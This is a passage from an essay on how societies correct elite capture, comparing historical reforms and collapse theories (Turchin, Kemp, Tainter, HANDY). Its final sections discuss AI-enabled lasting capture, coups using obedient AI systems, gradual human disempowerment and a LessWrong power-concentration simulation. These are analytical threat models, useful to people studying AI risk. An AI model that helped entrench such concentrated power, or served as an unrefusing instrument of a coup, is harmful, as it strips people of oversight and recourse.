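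For a theory of correction, the reason wages recovered matters more than the size of the gap. In Allen's model, new machines made capital scarce and profitable, owners reinvested their profits, and wages caught up once there was enough capital. *When Did Growth Begin?* attributes the stagnation to rapid population growth, which pushed wages down. Neither explanation depends on strikes or acts of Parliament. Reform may have helped, but anyone who credits it with the whole rise in wages after 1840 has to explain why these models fit so well without it.

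Reformers have a stronger claim to credit for the improvement in working conditions. The UK Parliament passed a first factory act in 1802, but the act had no inspectors. Its *Factories Act 1833* created them and set new rules on the employment of children. Parliament passed further acts in 1844 and 1847. The 1847 act limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day. An 1878 act consolidated the earlier ones.

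The 1833 act and the truck law, which Parliament had passed two years earlier, both dealt with industrial employers and workers who were afraid to complain. The 1833 act provided inspectors for factory workers immediately, though at first there were only four for the whole country. But miners had to enforce the truck law themselves until 1887.

### Four crises that stayed mild

The truck system and long factory hours were single abuses, but *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) studies whole societies that seemed to be heading for civil war or revolution and got through with much less violence. It uses structural-demographic theory to describe the pressures on each society, and then examines what the rulers did.

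**Rome, 494 to 287 BCE.** According to tradition, the crisis began when a crowd of plebeians, the citizens outside Rome's closed group of patrician families, occupied a hill north of the city. The patricians held the high offices and were taking over more of the farmland. Smallholders serving in the army had to borrow seed and animals from the patricians to keep their farms going, and creditors could force some debtors into bondage.

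Rome's patricians gave way slowly. Plebeians got their own officials, the tribunes, and later reforms redistributed land, cancelled debts, ended debt bondage and eased military service. In 287 BCE a law gave the plebeian assemblies the power to legislate. Patricians or other office-holders introduced all of these reforms. They had a practical motive, since Rome was at war in almost every decade and needed plebeians to fight and grow food.

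The peace lasted about 150 years. In 133 BCE a group of senators murdered the tribune Tiberius Gracchus, and Rome entered a century of intermittent civil war over much the same grievances about land and debt. Some of the gains had been lost long before that, as wealthy families had taken over much of the land intended for citizen farmers by the middle of the third century BCE.

**England, 1819 to 1838.** In the decades before 1819, wages fell, cities were overcrowded, and universities produced more ambitious graduates than there were good positions. At Peterloo in 1819, the authorities violently broke up a large crowd demanding the vote, and several people died. Parliament gave the vote to smaller property owners in 1832. Hoyer and colleagues credit this and later reforms to a large group within the political elite. They also stress that the state could afford the reforms despite its high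 debts.

Their account of England wrongly describes 1838 as the year the People's Charter passed. The Charter was a list of demands that campaigners published that year, and Parliament rejected the petitions for it. Almost all of the Chartist movement, including the nationwide strikes of 1842 and the riots of 1848, therefore came after the crisis they named after it. They also count the 1834 Poor Law as an attempt to increase support for people out of work, but it cut that support, and the riots against it helped to produce the Charter.

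Hoyer and colleagues' larger claim still holds despite these mistakes, since Britain did avoid a revolution and reform. But reform took longer than their dates suggest. An act of 1867 extended the vote to many working men in the towns. They say it extended the vote to all men, but nearly all men could vote only from 1918, and women on equal terms only from 1928. These gains have lasted.

**Russia, 1855 to 1881.** Alexander II inherited a losing war in Crimea, large debts, and millions of serfs (peasants legally tied to a landlord's estate). He freed the serfs in 1861 (Hoyer and colleagues give 1862), then reformed the courts, education and taxation. Most of the landowning nobility opposed emancipation, so to get it through he agreed that the peasants would pay for it.

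As a result, many freed peasants had less or worse land than before and paid about as much as they had as serfs. The nobles were unhappy too, and the number of their estates fell by 8.4 percent between 1862 and 1877. Radicals assassinated Alexander in 1881, and the monarchy fell in 1917, 56 years after emancipation. Hoyer and colleagues concede that Russia may have delayed its crisis rather than avoided it. Ending legal bondage was a huge change, but judged by what peasants had to pay, emancipation would fail the test that a correction must halve the harm.

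**The United States, 1914 to 1939.** Hoyer and colleagues give these dates for the crisis, although their abstract places it in the late twentieth and early twenty-first centuries, presumably an error for a century earlier. The pressures had built up since the Civil War. Workers' pay fell behind economic growth, the number of millionaires soared, and strikes repeatedly turned violent.

Reform also started before 1914. In 1902 President Theodore Roosevelt's government mediated a coal strike instead of breaking it, and in 1908 Congress made it easier for injured railway workers to claim compensation. A federal income tax followed in 1913. The largest reforms came under Franklin Roosevelt during the Great Depression, with public works, pensions, unemployment insurance and a legal right to organise. The right to organise came from the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which Hoyer and colleagues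 misdate to 1933.

Several very rich men supported parts of this programme. The banker J. P. Morgan encouraged the compromise of 1902. Henry Ford doubled his workers' pay in 1914, though he fought unions all his life. John D. Rockefeller Jr. was a part-owner of the Colorado mines where a strike turned into armed conflict in 1913 and 1914. Afterwards he let his employees elect representatives to bargain informally with management. This was a big change in his position, but the workers wanted more, and the 1935 act later banned organisations that the employer controlled.

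Hoyer and colleagues think the gains lasted until the financial deregulation of the 1970s and 1980s. That meets the 25-year test for a lasting correction, even though some of the harm later returned. The gains also missed many people from the start. The 1935 act excluded farm and domestic workers, including a large share of Black workers in the South.

### Willing elites or convenient empires

Hoyer and colleagues offer two explanations of why these crises stayed mild, and they do not fully choose between them.

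*When Collapse Wasn't Inevitable*, a summary from the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute where several of the researchers work, gives a hopeful explanation based on what rulers did. It lists three reasons the reforms worked: much of the elite accepted some loss of wealth or privilege, the reforms dealt with several grievances at once, and the state had the money and staff to keep them going. Russia is the best evidence for this, because it had the least elite support and the weakest finances, and its gains were the shortest-lived of the four.

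The pessimistic explanation is that reform depended on harming other peoples. All four states had expanded by conquest in the decades before their crises, which gave them land and money to distribute. Rome settled its surplus citizens in colonies. Millions of people left England, and from the 1820s the government subsidised some of their passages. Their settlement was catastrophic for the indigenous peoples already living there. Enemies abroad also gave rulers a reason to keep their own population healthy and loyal. Without wars to fight, elites might have seen little point in reform.

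Conquest and emigration can't be the whole explanation. France and Spain also had empires, yet both had revolutions while Britain did not. Ireland lost a larger share of its people to emigration than England and still had more political violence. But an empire may still be necessary. All four societies had one when they reformed, so these cases leave open whether a country with nothing to conquer and nowhere to send its unemployed could reform too.

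The hopeful explanation also has a problem, because elite support is hard to distinguish from success. No reform can pass in a republic of patricians or a parliament of landowners unless part of the elite votes for it. The theory is useful for prediction only if elite support is measured before the vote. Partial support can even be dangerous. Tiberius Gracchus had wealthy allies, and their split with the other senators led to civil war.

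Hoyer and colleagues also chose these four cases because they turned out well, from a much larger collection of crises that mostly ended worse. The cases therefore can't show how often societies with willing elites and capable states failed anyway.

Hoyer, Francois and colleagues add one failure for contrast in a shorter policy paper. During floods and plague in fourteenth-century Egypt, the Mamluk rulers spent heavily on monuments to themselves instead of relief, and civil war followed. They write that the empire collapsed soon afterwards, but the Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. If anything, Egypt's case suggests that a regime can refuse to reform, go through a civil war and still last for generations.

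Hoyer and colleagues think reform works best early, while the state still has money and the elite can still cooperate. But the elite also gains most from the existing arrangements in those years, so it has the least reason to change them. In the imaginary town, the council could most easily replace the company's software in the second or third year, when the banks and employers would be most pleased with it.

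### From recognised harm to effective remedy

In the table below, the count of years for each harm starts with a law, petition, protest or uprising that shows people had recognised it. It ends with the first measure that gave most of the victims, or a large group of them, real relief. Other starting points are defensible. Counting British truck from the first act in 1465 would add 366 years. Hoyer and colleagues start the Russian crisis in 1855, which would cut the wait for emancipation to six years, but the table starts with the Decembrist revolt of 1825, whose leaders already wanted to abolish serfdom. With the table's starting points, every remedy took more than a generation, and the median wait was 56 years.

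| Harm | Recognised by | Effective remedy | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in British factories | 1802, first factory act | 1833, act with inspectors | 31 |
| Serfdom in Russia | 1825, Decembrist revolt | 1861, legal emancipation, with heavy payments afterwards | 36 |
| Exclusion of British workers from the vote | 1819, Peterloo | 1867, vote for many working men in towns (nearly all men in 1918) | 48 (99) |
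| Truck in Britain | 1831, general ban | 1887, enforcement by inspectors | 56 |
| Industrial workers' lack of bargaining rights in the United States | 1877, national railway strike | 1935, National Labor Relations Act | 58 |
| Company scrip in the United States | 1843, petitions in Pennsylvania | 1938, federal ban | 95 |
| Debt and political exclusion in Rome | 494 BCE, first plebeian protest | 287 BCE, plebeian assemblies gain power to legislate | 207 |

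## The case that elite capture ends in collapse

British miners waited 56 years for a truck law that officials enforced, and the state was never in much danger during that time. Some theorists would call the state's stability luck. They argue that an elite that keeps taking more from everyone else weakens the workforce and the government it depends on, until a drought, a lost war or a quarrel among the rich makes the whole society collapse. If they are right, elite capture cannot last, and a society that failed to reform its predatory systems would lose them anyway, along with much that people wanted to keep.

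### Too many people near the top

Structural-demographic theory is the most developed version of this argument. The sociologist Jack Goldstone set it out in 1991 to explain early modern revolutions, and the complexity scientist Peter Turchin later built equations for it. Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes because pressure builds slowly enough to measure, but the trigger is almost impossible to predict. In Tunisia in 2010, the trigger was a fruit vendor setting himself on fire.

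The pressure starts when more people want work than employers need. Pay then falls behind the growth of the economy, and the difference goes to the people who own land and businesses. Turchin calls this transfer the wealth pump. It makes the existing elite richer and lets some clever or lucky commoners make fortunes and join them. After a few decades there are more rich and highly educated people than senior posts for them, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Some of those who miss out become counter-elites, people with training and contacts who turn against the system. The government's finances also tend to suffer, because the rich resist taxes but want public jobs for their children.

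Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, combines all this in a Political Stress Indicator, which is the product of three terms:

Stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Mass mobilisation potential rises as the typical wage falls relative to GDP per person. It also rises with the share of people in cities, where crowds gather easily, and the share aged 20 to 29, the age group most open to radical movements. Elite mobilisation potential rises as the average elite income falls relative to GDP per person, and as the number of elites per government post rises. State fiscal distress is public debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by a measure of distrust in the state.

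Here is how the indicator might change in an invented country over thirty years.

| Term | Ingredient | Start | Thirty years later | Effect on stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | Typical wage relative to GDP per person | 1.0 | 0.8 | × 1.25 |
| Mass | Share of people in cities | 60% | 72% | × 1.2 |
| Mass | Share aged 20 to 29 | 15% | 16.5% | × 1.1 |
| Elite | Elite income relative to GDP per person | 10 | 8 | × 1.25 |
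| Elite | Elites per government post | 1.0 | 1.6 | × 1.6 |
| State | Debt as a share of GDP | 50% | 75% | × 1.5 |
| State | Share of people who distrust the state | 40% | 60% | × 1.5 |

The mass term grows to 1.65 times its starting value, the elite term to 2 times, and the state term to 2.25 times, so their product is 7.4 times as high as at the start. The theory's main attraction is that it explains how seven changes can produce such a large increase when none of them looks alarming by itself.

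But the dramatic result comes from multiplying the three terms, which Turchin introduces as an assumption. Their average would have less than doubled. Multiplication also allows one low term to cancel two high ones. If the hypothetical government had cut its debt to 10 percent of GDP, the indicator would end almost where it began, despite poorer workers, frustrated elites and the same rise in distrust. A government that taxed a booming AI industry could be in that position.

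The indicator has no defined level that signals danger either. Turchin drops the constants because he only wants to track changes over time, so a reading of 7.4 can't be converted into a probability of revolution.

The theory's record is respectable but short. Turchin's *Research Framework* lists work that reproduces the timing of unrest in about twenty past societies, and a 2010 forecast that the United States would become unstable around 2020. His *Why Unrest and Political Violence Is Predicted to Peak in the 2020s* (2016) explains that about 40 American social indicators changed direction in the 1970s. The riots of 2020 and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 fit the forecast well, but they were far milder than a civil war, let alone a collapse.

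In Poland, too, unrest did not lead to the collapse of the state. Stachowiak and Pasek (2024), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, found that a simulated version of the indicator closely matched the fall of communism there. Yet the state kept working despite the high stress, and in 1989 the government negotiated with the opposition, held an election and gave up power when it lost. High stress also preceded reform in early Rome and nineteenth-century England, so the indicator may help to predict when a crisis will come but not how it will end. CrisisDB allows a better test of that.

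A further weakness is that the word "elite" is vague. It can mean Roman senators, Russian landowners, American millionaires or law graduates, and the theory also counts people who aspire to such positions. Nearly every society has some ambitious group that is short of jobs, so a historian who chooses the group after the crisis will probably find that it was too large.

### Lawyers and horses

In an essay on generative AI, Turchin argues that the usual debate about machines and jobs leaves out social power. His extreme example is the horse, whose numbers in the United States fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 as cars and tractors spread. Despite their strength, horses could do nothing about this, and society hardly noticed.

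American men without college degrees have done better than the horses but worse than other Americans. Their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, and more recently their life expectancy has fallen. Turchin cites economists who attribute the low wages more to workers' loss of bargaining power than to supply and demand. In his own equation, wages depend on output per person, the demand for labour relative to supply, and a third factor that covers unions, laws, social norms and coercion. AI could reduce wages both by doing the work, which lowers demand for labour, and by making strikes less effective, which weakens workers' bargaining power.

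Turchin thinks discontented workers cannot make a revolution without organisers from the counter-elite, and he expects AI to create these organisers by taking graduates' jobs. He worries most about lawyers, since Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Among new law graduates who report a starting salary, about a quarter earn near $190,000, about half earn near $60,000, and almost none earn an amount in between. Many graduates owe $160,000 or more. He cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work. He writes that past societies in this position usually had a revolution, a civil war or both, and he expects the shock to last about a decade.

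This could happen quickly in the imaginary town. Suppose its council has 300 posts that require a degree and 450 people who want them. If the company's software lets the council cut the posts to 200, the number of candidates per post rises from 1.5 to 2.25. Elite mobilisation potential rises by half, even though the town has no more graduates than before.

Lawyers lead many revolutions, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they also fill parliaments and cabinets in stable democracies. The list of famous rebels needs to be compared with the lawyers who never rebelled. Turchin conceded to a reader that the number of Americans in the most rebellious age group is now falling, though he doesn't think age is the most important factor. When another reader doubted that peaceful reform was still possible, he pointed out that the United States had achieved it in the Progressive and New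 Deal eras.

The horse comparison also weakens Turchin's forecast. Horses disappeared quietly because nobody needed them and they could not organise. If AI left people in the same position, his own reasoning implies that the elite could abandon them without a revolt. He predicts trouble because he thinks displaced graduates would keep skills and connections that still mattered.

### How Goliaths grow and weaken

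Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) covers five thousand years. Kemp dislikes the word "civilisation", so he calls large, unequal societies Goliaths. A Goliath is a collection of hierarchies, such as masters over slaves, men over women and rich over poor, that the people at the top maintain by violence.

On the podcast The Great Simplification, Kemp explains why the first Goliaths appeared in only a few places. People in Papua New Guinea started farming about as early as the Egyptians did but never formed a state. They grew bananas, yams and taro, which do not keep well, whereas wheat ripens all at once in plain view and can last for decades in a granary, so a ruler can see it, take it and store it. Kemp calls goods like wheat lootable resources. A Goliath also needs weapons that a small group can monopolise, such as bronze swords, and what he calls caged land, territory that people cannot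 easily leave, such as Egypt's farmland with desert on both sides. Hirschman's point about exit applies here too, since rulers have to bargain with people who can walk away.

Once a Goliath exists, Kemp argues, its elite takes a growing share of the wealth. Its members use their wealth to buy officials, soldiers and favourable stories, which bring in more wealth. This makes the society brittle in several ways. Too many elites compete for power, as in Turchin's theory. Corruption spreads and trust falls. Rulers conquer more distant lands that cost more to hold, and work the fields and mines harder for less, which Kemp calls diminishing returns on extraction. Rome's silver mines in Spain show signs of depletion. Rulers also react slowly to danger because their wealth protects them from its early effects. The society then collapses under a drought, an epidemic or an invasion that a healthier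 one would have survived.

Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame* describes how the houses at Çatalhöyük, a large settlement founded about 9,000 years ago in what is now Turkey, were much alike for about a thousand years. Then they began to differ in size, and inequality roughly doubled within three centuries. A few centuries later the settlement was empty. At Teotihuacan, near modern Mexico City, people tore down a temple used for human sacrifice and apparently shared the city's wealth more equally for a time. The old oligarchy later returned, and the city burned. If archaeologists have read the remains correctly, Teotihuacan corrected course, but the correction was undone and the city then collapsed.

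Inequality preceded collapse in these places, but it also preceded most other events in their history. Kemp mentions a comparison of 48 past societies, which on average had reached about three-quarters of the highest inequality they could have sustained. Rome was close to that average. If most large societies were very unequal most of the time, high inequality can't explain why one fell in a particular century while another lasted. Archaeologists recognise inequality by large houses, rich graves and monuments, which societies also build while they are growing.

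### How many collapses Kemp counted

News reports make the evidence sound larger than it is. Tangermann writes in *Rude Awakening* that Kemp's book covers the collapse of more than 400 societies. But Kemp told The Great Simplification that his database, MOROS (short for "mortality of states"), began with roughly 440 states, and that only a small share of them collapsed. He calls collapse "a fairly rare phenomenon" and says he studied a couple of dozen cases in depth.

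The other published figures are smaller. Wismayer gives 300 states. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* gives 324 for the study that used the database, and Resilience, a website about environmental and social change, gives 324 for the database itself. Most likely, the researchers dropped about a hundred states from the original set before publishing. All of these figures count states, including those that did not collapse.

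That study, *The vulnerability of aging states*, which Marten Scheffer led and Kemp worked on, found that a state's risk of ending rises during its first 200 years and then levels off, so that some states last for millennia. "Ending" includes conquest and coups, after which life may continue much as before. The result suggests that something weakens states from within as they age, but the researchers leave open whether it is inequality or something else. Kemp's claim about inequality therefore rests mainly on his couple of dozen close studies, which he selected himself.

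His definition of collapse may also exclude two of the examples he uses to argue that collapse can help ordinary people. In the podcast he reserves "societal collapse" for cases in which several power structures, such as the government, the economy and the population, fall apart together. If only the government falls, he calls it a state failure. Somalia in 1991 may not qualify as a collapse, and the Black Death probably doesn't, because it killed up to half of Europe's population but left most of its kingdoms in place.

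### Who gains when a state falls

That case is the most surprising part of Kemp's argument, and some of it is strong. Kemp says that by the end of the western Roman Empire, the richest 1.5 percent took about a third of economic output, and taxes made it hard for farmers to raise large families. People grew taller after the empire fell, but according to Wismayer, in its last years they had been eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if the trend from before Roman rule had continued. In the decade after Somalia's government fell, Kemp says, maternal mortality dropped by 30 percent, overall mortality by 24 percent and extreme poverty by 20 percent. The historian Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* also counts state collapse among the few forces that have greatly reduced inequality.

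The eight centimetres depend on a trend that might have stopped for other reasons. Crowded towns and long-distance trade spread disease, which can stunt children even when they eat well, so Romans may have been shorter partly because they lived in a richer and better-connected world. Wealthy Romans also often cremated their dead, so fewer of their bones survive to measure. The Somali figures start from the last years of a violent dictatorship and omit the famine of 1991 and 1992, which probably killed more than 200,000 people.

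People's experiences also varied by place. Kemp contrasts a market town in Roman Britain, which lost its baths, coins and soldiers within one lifetime, with a peasant in Spain who might have noticed only that the tax collector spoke a different language.

Kemp doesn't expect such benefits from a collapse today. The full title of CSER's *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* (2019), which introduces one of his earlier essays, adds "but a dark future". In the past, when a state failed, its neighbours still functioned. Kemp thinks countries now form a single global Goliath, with shared supply chains and nuclear weapons, so the next collapse could affect everyone at once. He compares economic development to a ladder that loses its rungs as people climb, leaving them further to fall. He doesn't think the collapse has begun, but he considers "self-termination" the most likely outcome, through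 war, climate change, engineered disease or AI.

Kemp describes two other futures on The Great Simplification. In the better one, which he considers the least likely, people share power more equally, for example by letting randomly chosen citizens decide on dangerous projects. In the other, which he calls the Silicon Goliath, technology prevents disaster but makes domination easier. Mass surveillance replaces caged land, autonomous weapons replace bronze swords, and data becomes the new lootable resource. Living standards might even rise while freedom disappears.

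The imaginary town has some of this already. The company can see, take and store what it knows about every resident, and nobody can leave easily, but it has no army. The Silicon Goliath also makes it harder to cite Kemp as proof that capture ends in collapse, because it is a form of lasting capture. His historical argument depends on rulers who overworked people and land and then failed to notice trouble. A ruler with good sensors and machines for labour might avoid both mistakes.

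### A model in four equations

Historical cases always differ in many ways at once. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, avoid this problem by leaving history out and simulating a society with four quantities: commoners (C), elites (E), nature (N) and stored wealth (W). They adapted the classic equations for wolves and rabbits, with people as the wolves and nature as the rabbits. With simpler letters than theirs, the yearly changes are:

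- Change in C = (commoner birth rate − commoner death rate) × C
- Change in E = (elite birth rate − elite death rate) × E
- Change in N = γN(λ − N) − δCN
- Change in W = δCN − p(sC + κsE)

Nature regrows at a speed set by γ, up to a maximum of λ, and regrows fastest at half that maximum. Each commoner turns some of it into wealth at the rate δ, while elites produce nothing. Each commoner receives a subsistence wage, s, and each elite receives κ times as much. The factor p equals 1 while stored wealth is ample and falls towards 0 as it runs out, which cuts everyone's pay in proportion.

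Hunger then raises the death rate from 1 percent a year to as much as 7 percent. But elites start from a much higher income, so if κ is 100, they are safe until pay has fallen to 1 percent of normal, while commoners begin to starve as soon as pay is cut. Motesharrei and colleagues think this explains how rulers can carry on as usual during a disaster. Kemp makes a similar point about protected elites, and either explanation would fit the town's bankers, who would be the last to suffer from its expensive loans.

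An equal society, with no elites, can also collapse, depending on how fast people use up nature. At the best rate, the population rises smoothly and levels off. At 2.5 times that rate, it overshoots and swings up and down before settling at a lower level. At four times the rate, the society goes through endless booms and crashes, and at 5.5 times, it destroys nature and dies out.

One simulation takes the smooth case and adds a tiny elite with κ set to 100. For about 500 years almost nothing looks different, because the elite starts at one thousandth of a person in the published settings. Its birth rate is 3 percent and its death rate 1 percent, so it doubles every 35 years. After 500 years there are about 20 elites and some 75,000 commoners. At the same growth rate, there would be 750 elites by about year 680, consuming as much as all the commoners together. The stores run down, the commoners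 starve, and production stops because nobody is left to work. The elites die last, while nature recovers. Motesharrei and colleagues call this a Type-L collapse, for loss of labour, and suggest the Maya of Yucatán as a possible example.

That story depends on the elite continuing to multiply while each member consumes as much as 100 commoners. Real elites have fewer children, lose their fortunes, or kill one another, as in structural-demographic theory. Motesharrei and colleagues admit that holding κ constant is a limitation, and say the model is meant for thought experiments, not for describing actual cases. They also assume that new technology has no overall effect on how fast people use resources, which is a large assumption to carry over to AI. The World Socialist Web Site (2014) calls the model's neglect of history a fatal flaw. This criticism is unfair to the model as a thought experiment,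 but it does apply when someone cites the model as evidence about a particular country.

The model doesn't even show that great inequality must end in collapse. In another simulation, κ is 10, birth rates are 6.5 percent for commoners and 2 percent for elites, and the society settles into a stable balance. Motesharrei and colleagues present this as a soft landing, but it amounts to extreme and lasting elite capture. Their equations imply that each commoner gets one-twelfth of a subsistence wage and that 6.5 percent of commoners die every year, which gives an average life of about 15 years.

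### If the elite no longer needed workers

Motesharrei and colleagues' equations can easily be adapted to an economy run by machines, though their paper does not simulate one. If machines, M, do all the work, δCN becomes δMN in the third and fourth equations. Commoners then appear in the wealth equation only through their consumption, which reduces wealth.

This removes the cause of the Type-L collapse, because production continues when commoners starve and the stores last longer. With κ at 100 and the original birth rates, the elites keep multiplying until everyone's pay is below 1 percent of normal. The commoners' death rate is then nearly 7 percent a year and their birth rate 3 percent, so their number halves about every 17 years. A population loss on that scale would count as a collapse, but the elites responsible for it would survive and remain in charge.

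Natural resources could still run out. In the original model, a shrinking workforce uses less of them, which gives them time to recover. Machines would not slow down when people died, so an elite that built too many could ruin itself even faster than in that model.

The commoners in these equations never strike, vote or revolt. The model treats rebellion as another cause of death, so commoners can hurt the elite only by dying, which deprives it of their labor. If machines do that work, their deaths no longer hurt the elite. Real people have other kinds of leverage, but the inference shows how much of this theory of collapse depends on the elite needing other people's work, as every past elite did.

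### Collapse without a predator

Tainter's explanation of collapse does not depend on a predatory elite. He argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules that all require energy and labour. The easiest and most effective solutions come first. Later ones take more resources and achieve less, until a society uses nearly everything it has to maintain itself and has no reserves for a bad decade. Plunder covered the cost of Rome's early conquests, but later emperors had to defend long frontiers with taxes and with coins that contained less and less silver.

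The town council could fail in the same way even if its staff were honest and no one had captured it. Its first $1 million of fraud checks might recover $5 million, the second $1.5 million and the third only $600,000. If the council responds to each new problem by adding another department that costs more than it brings in, it will run out of money.

Tainter also objects to all theories that blame elites. Exploitation and bad government are normal in societies with rulers, including those that last for centuries, so they can't by themselves explain why some collapse. His own theory has a similar weakness, because nobody has a good measure of complexity or its returns, and a historian who knows that a state fell can always find some spending that had stopped paying off.

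The two explanations are hard to separate in late Rome, where both the cost of government and the share going to the rich were high. Their remedies differ more clearly. If Kemp is right, dividing wealth and power more equally makes a society safer. If Tainter is right, it may do little, because an equal society still has to pay for solving its problems, and it needs a cheaper way to run things or a new source of energy. AI might make running things cheaper. Software that did the work of half the officials would postpone the breakdown Tainter describes, whether the government was predatory or decent.

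## The case that AI-backed elite capture lasts

If machines supplied all the labour, revenue and soldiers that a ruling elite needed, the society it had captured might never break down. Its people might also be unable to reform it, because their rulers would no longer need anything from them. No country has reached this condition, so those who warn of it argue mainly from what has restrained rulers until now.

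### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These institutions also need human work and thought to run, so they have to keep most people alive and fairly cooperative. The paper adds that the second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has depended on people.

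States have committed genocide and taken away basic rights. But on this view, even the worst regimes needed human workers and guards, which left people some influence, and regimes that could not meet basic needs eventually collapsed. The collapses that Luke Kemp studied would then have limited how bad rule could get, and AI could remove that limit.

Companies sell mostly to people who earn their money working for companies. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent of it for over a century. If AI does most of the work, ordinary people will account for less of the spending, and companies will have less reason to make what they want. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow and then collapse before machines can do everything. That pattern would hinder reform, since workers would have little to complain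 about until shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

Harmful beliefs have also been limited, because those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such beliefs going without human followers. A small example is "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

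Governments could need people less too. A government funded by AI companies' profits loses less by neglecting its schools. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay an order they dislike, but an obedient AI system would do neither. Surveillance could also let a government stop a protest before it grew. If people could hardly mobilise, Turchin's stress indicator would stay low however fiercely the elite quarrelled.

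Quarrels within the elite might still bring down a particular ruler. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by the research organisation Forethought, suggests that someone who seized power could later replace even loyal supporters with AI systems, which would make the new regime unusually stable. The ruler would then have fewer people to fear, but would still have to fear whoever built and maintained those systems, because the regime would depend on them.

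### When one institution can no longer restrain another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies also influence the state that most people expect to restrain them, and that the state also influences the voters who are expected to restrain it. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their money to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could use their profits to weaken regulation, automate more work and earn larger profits. Governments that relied on those profits could then use AI to influence what voters believe.

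A basic income funded by taxes on AI companies can prevent destitution and still leave people with less leverage over the state. Suppose workers provide 70 percent of a government's revenue, so that a month-long general strike would soon leave it short of money. Thirty years later they provide 10 percent, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income. The government can now outlast a strike, and it has gained leverage over the strikers because they depend on its payments.

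Oil states are the usual precedent, because their governments can fund themselves with oil income instead of taxing citizens. The paper *Position* (2026), which calls for taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to serve citizens, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for health care and many public jobs. Those two countries are better evidence that people can live comfortably and still have almost no say in how their country is run.

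Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are comfortable but powerless, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. An economy of the first kind might not be a predatory system, since it could give people more than it took. But they would have little protection if its owners later decided to take more.

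Oil income has not made every regime secure. Iran's monarchy fell in 1979 after strikes joined by oil workers, whose labour it still needed.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is also only partly about elites, because they think power could pass to AI systems that work too fast for even their owners to supervise. Owning a great deal at the start may not keep an elite in power, since English landowners lost power to industrialists during the industrial revolution. An elite could therefore capture a state and later lose control of it without anyone else regaining influence.

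They propose limits on what AI may decide or own, taxes on AI revenue, and faster democratic procedures. They expect the limits and taxes to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it.

### A simulation in which reform comes too late

*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post for LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, turns similar worries into a forecast. Its author thinks that even AI that reliably obeys its operators could increase the danger, because it would be a better tool for whoever controls it. The page carries an automated rejection notice citing the forum's rule against text written or edited by a language model. The forecast is therefore one person's unreviewed estimate, but the author states the assumptions behind it.

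In the accompanying simulation, *AI Power Concentration*, leading AI companies use their systems to speed up their own research, so their lead grows, and they gain from the labour they replace. Public awareness rises with visible unemployment after a delay of 1.5 years. New policy follows awareness after another 2.5 years. Meanwhile the companies spend more on lobbying as they grow, which weakens both new laws and old ones. The central formula is:

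Effective restraint = policy strength × (1 − elite capture)

| Policy strength | Elite capture | Effective restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

At a capture of 0.9, a fairly strong law achieves almost nothing. The post calls this a "reaction illusion", because legislators appear to be acting while the companies carry on much as before. At that level, strengthening the law from 0.6 to 0.7 adds only 0.01 to the restraint on companies, but reducing capture from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the restraint. This helps explain why the post's first recommendation is to limit lobbying and political donations.

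The delays between the first serious harm and the legal response add up to four years. AI capability would grow more than a hundredfold in that time, under the simulation's assumption that it doubles every seven months.

In the simulation, the crisis point comes when the leading AI companies hold 60 percent of economic power. The post puts that point in about 2031 if jobs disappear as fast as its author expects. In a slower scenario, based on public statements by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, it comes in about 2038 (the simulation's own page gives 2033 to 2036). With the gradual adoption that business leaders at Davos expect, it comes in about 2041. Effective restraint is below 8 percent at the crisis point in every scenario.

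The author estimates a 55 to 65 percent chance of "stable autocracy", or something equivalent, within 20 years. In that outcome, ten or fewer entities control more than 60 percent of the world's effective economic power, and ordinary democratic means cannot reverse their control.

A serious objection is that democracies have corrected concentrated power before, as the United States did by breaking up Standard Oil and AT&T and through the New Deal. The reply is that those reformers had an independent press, legislators with few financial ties to the companies, and a public that could see who was harming it. Most importantly, people kept their economic leverage while they organised. With AI, the job losses that alert people to the danger would also take away their power to respond.

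The argument about legislators makes past ones look better than they were. In 1908 the publisher William Randolph Hearst read out letters showing that Standard Oil had paid a sitting US senator, Joseph Foraker, and the Supreme Court still broke up the company three years later. The argument about leverage is much stronger. Britain took 56 years to enforce its truck law, but it needed its miners throughout.

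The author also doubts that freely available AI models would spread power, because running them on a large scale still takes computers, data and capital that few people own. *All Watched Over* (2026) describes a similar worry, that ever larger data centres could make concentrated power the "default path".

### What the simulation assumes

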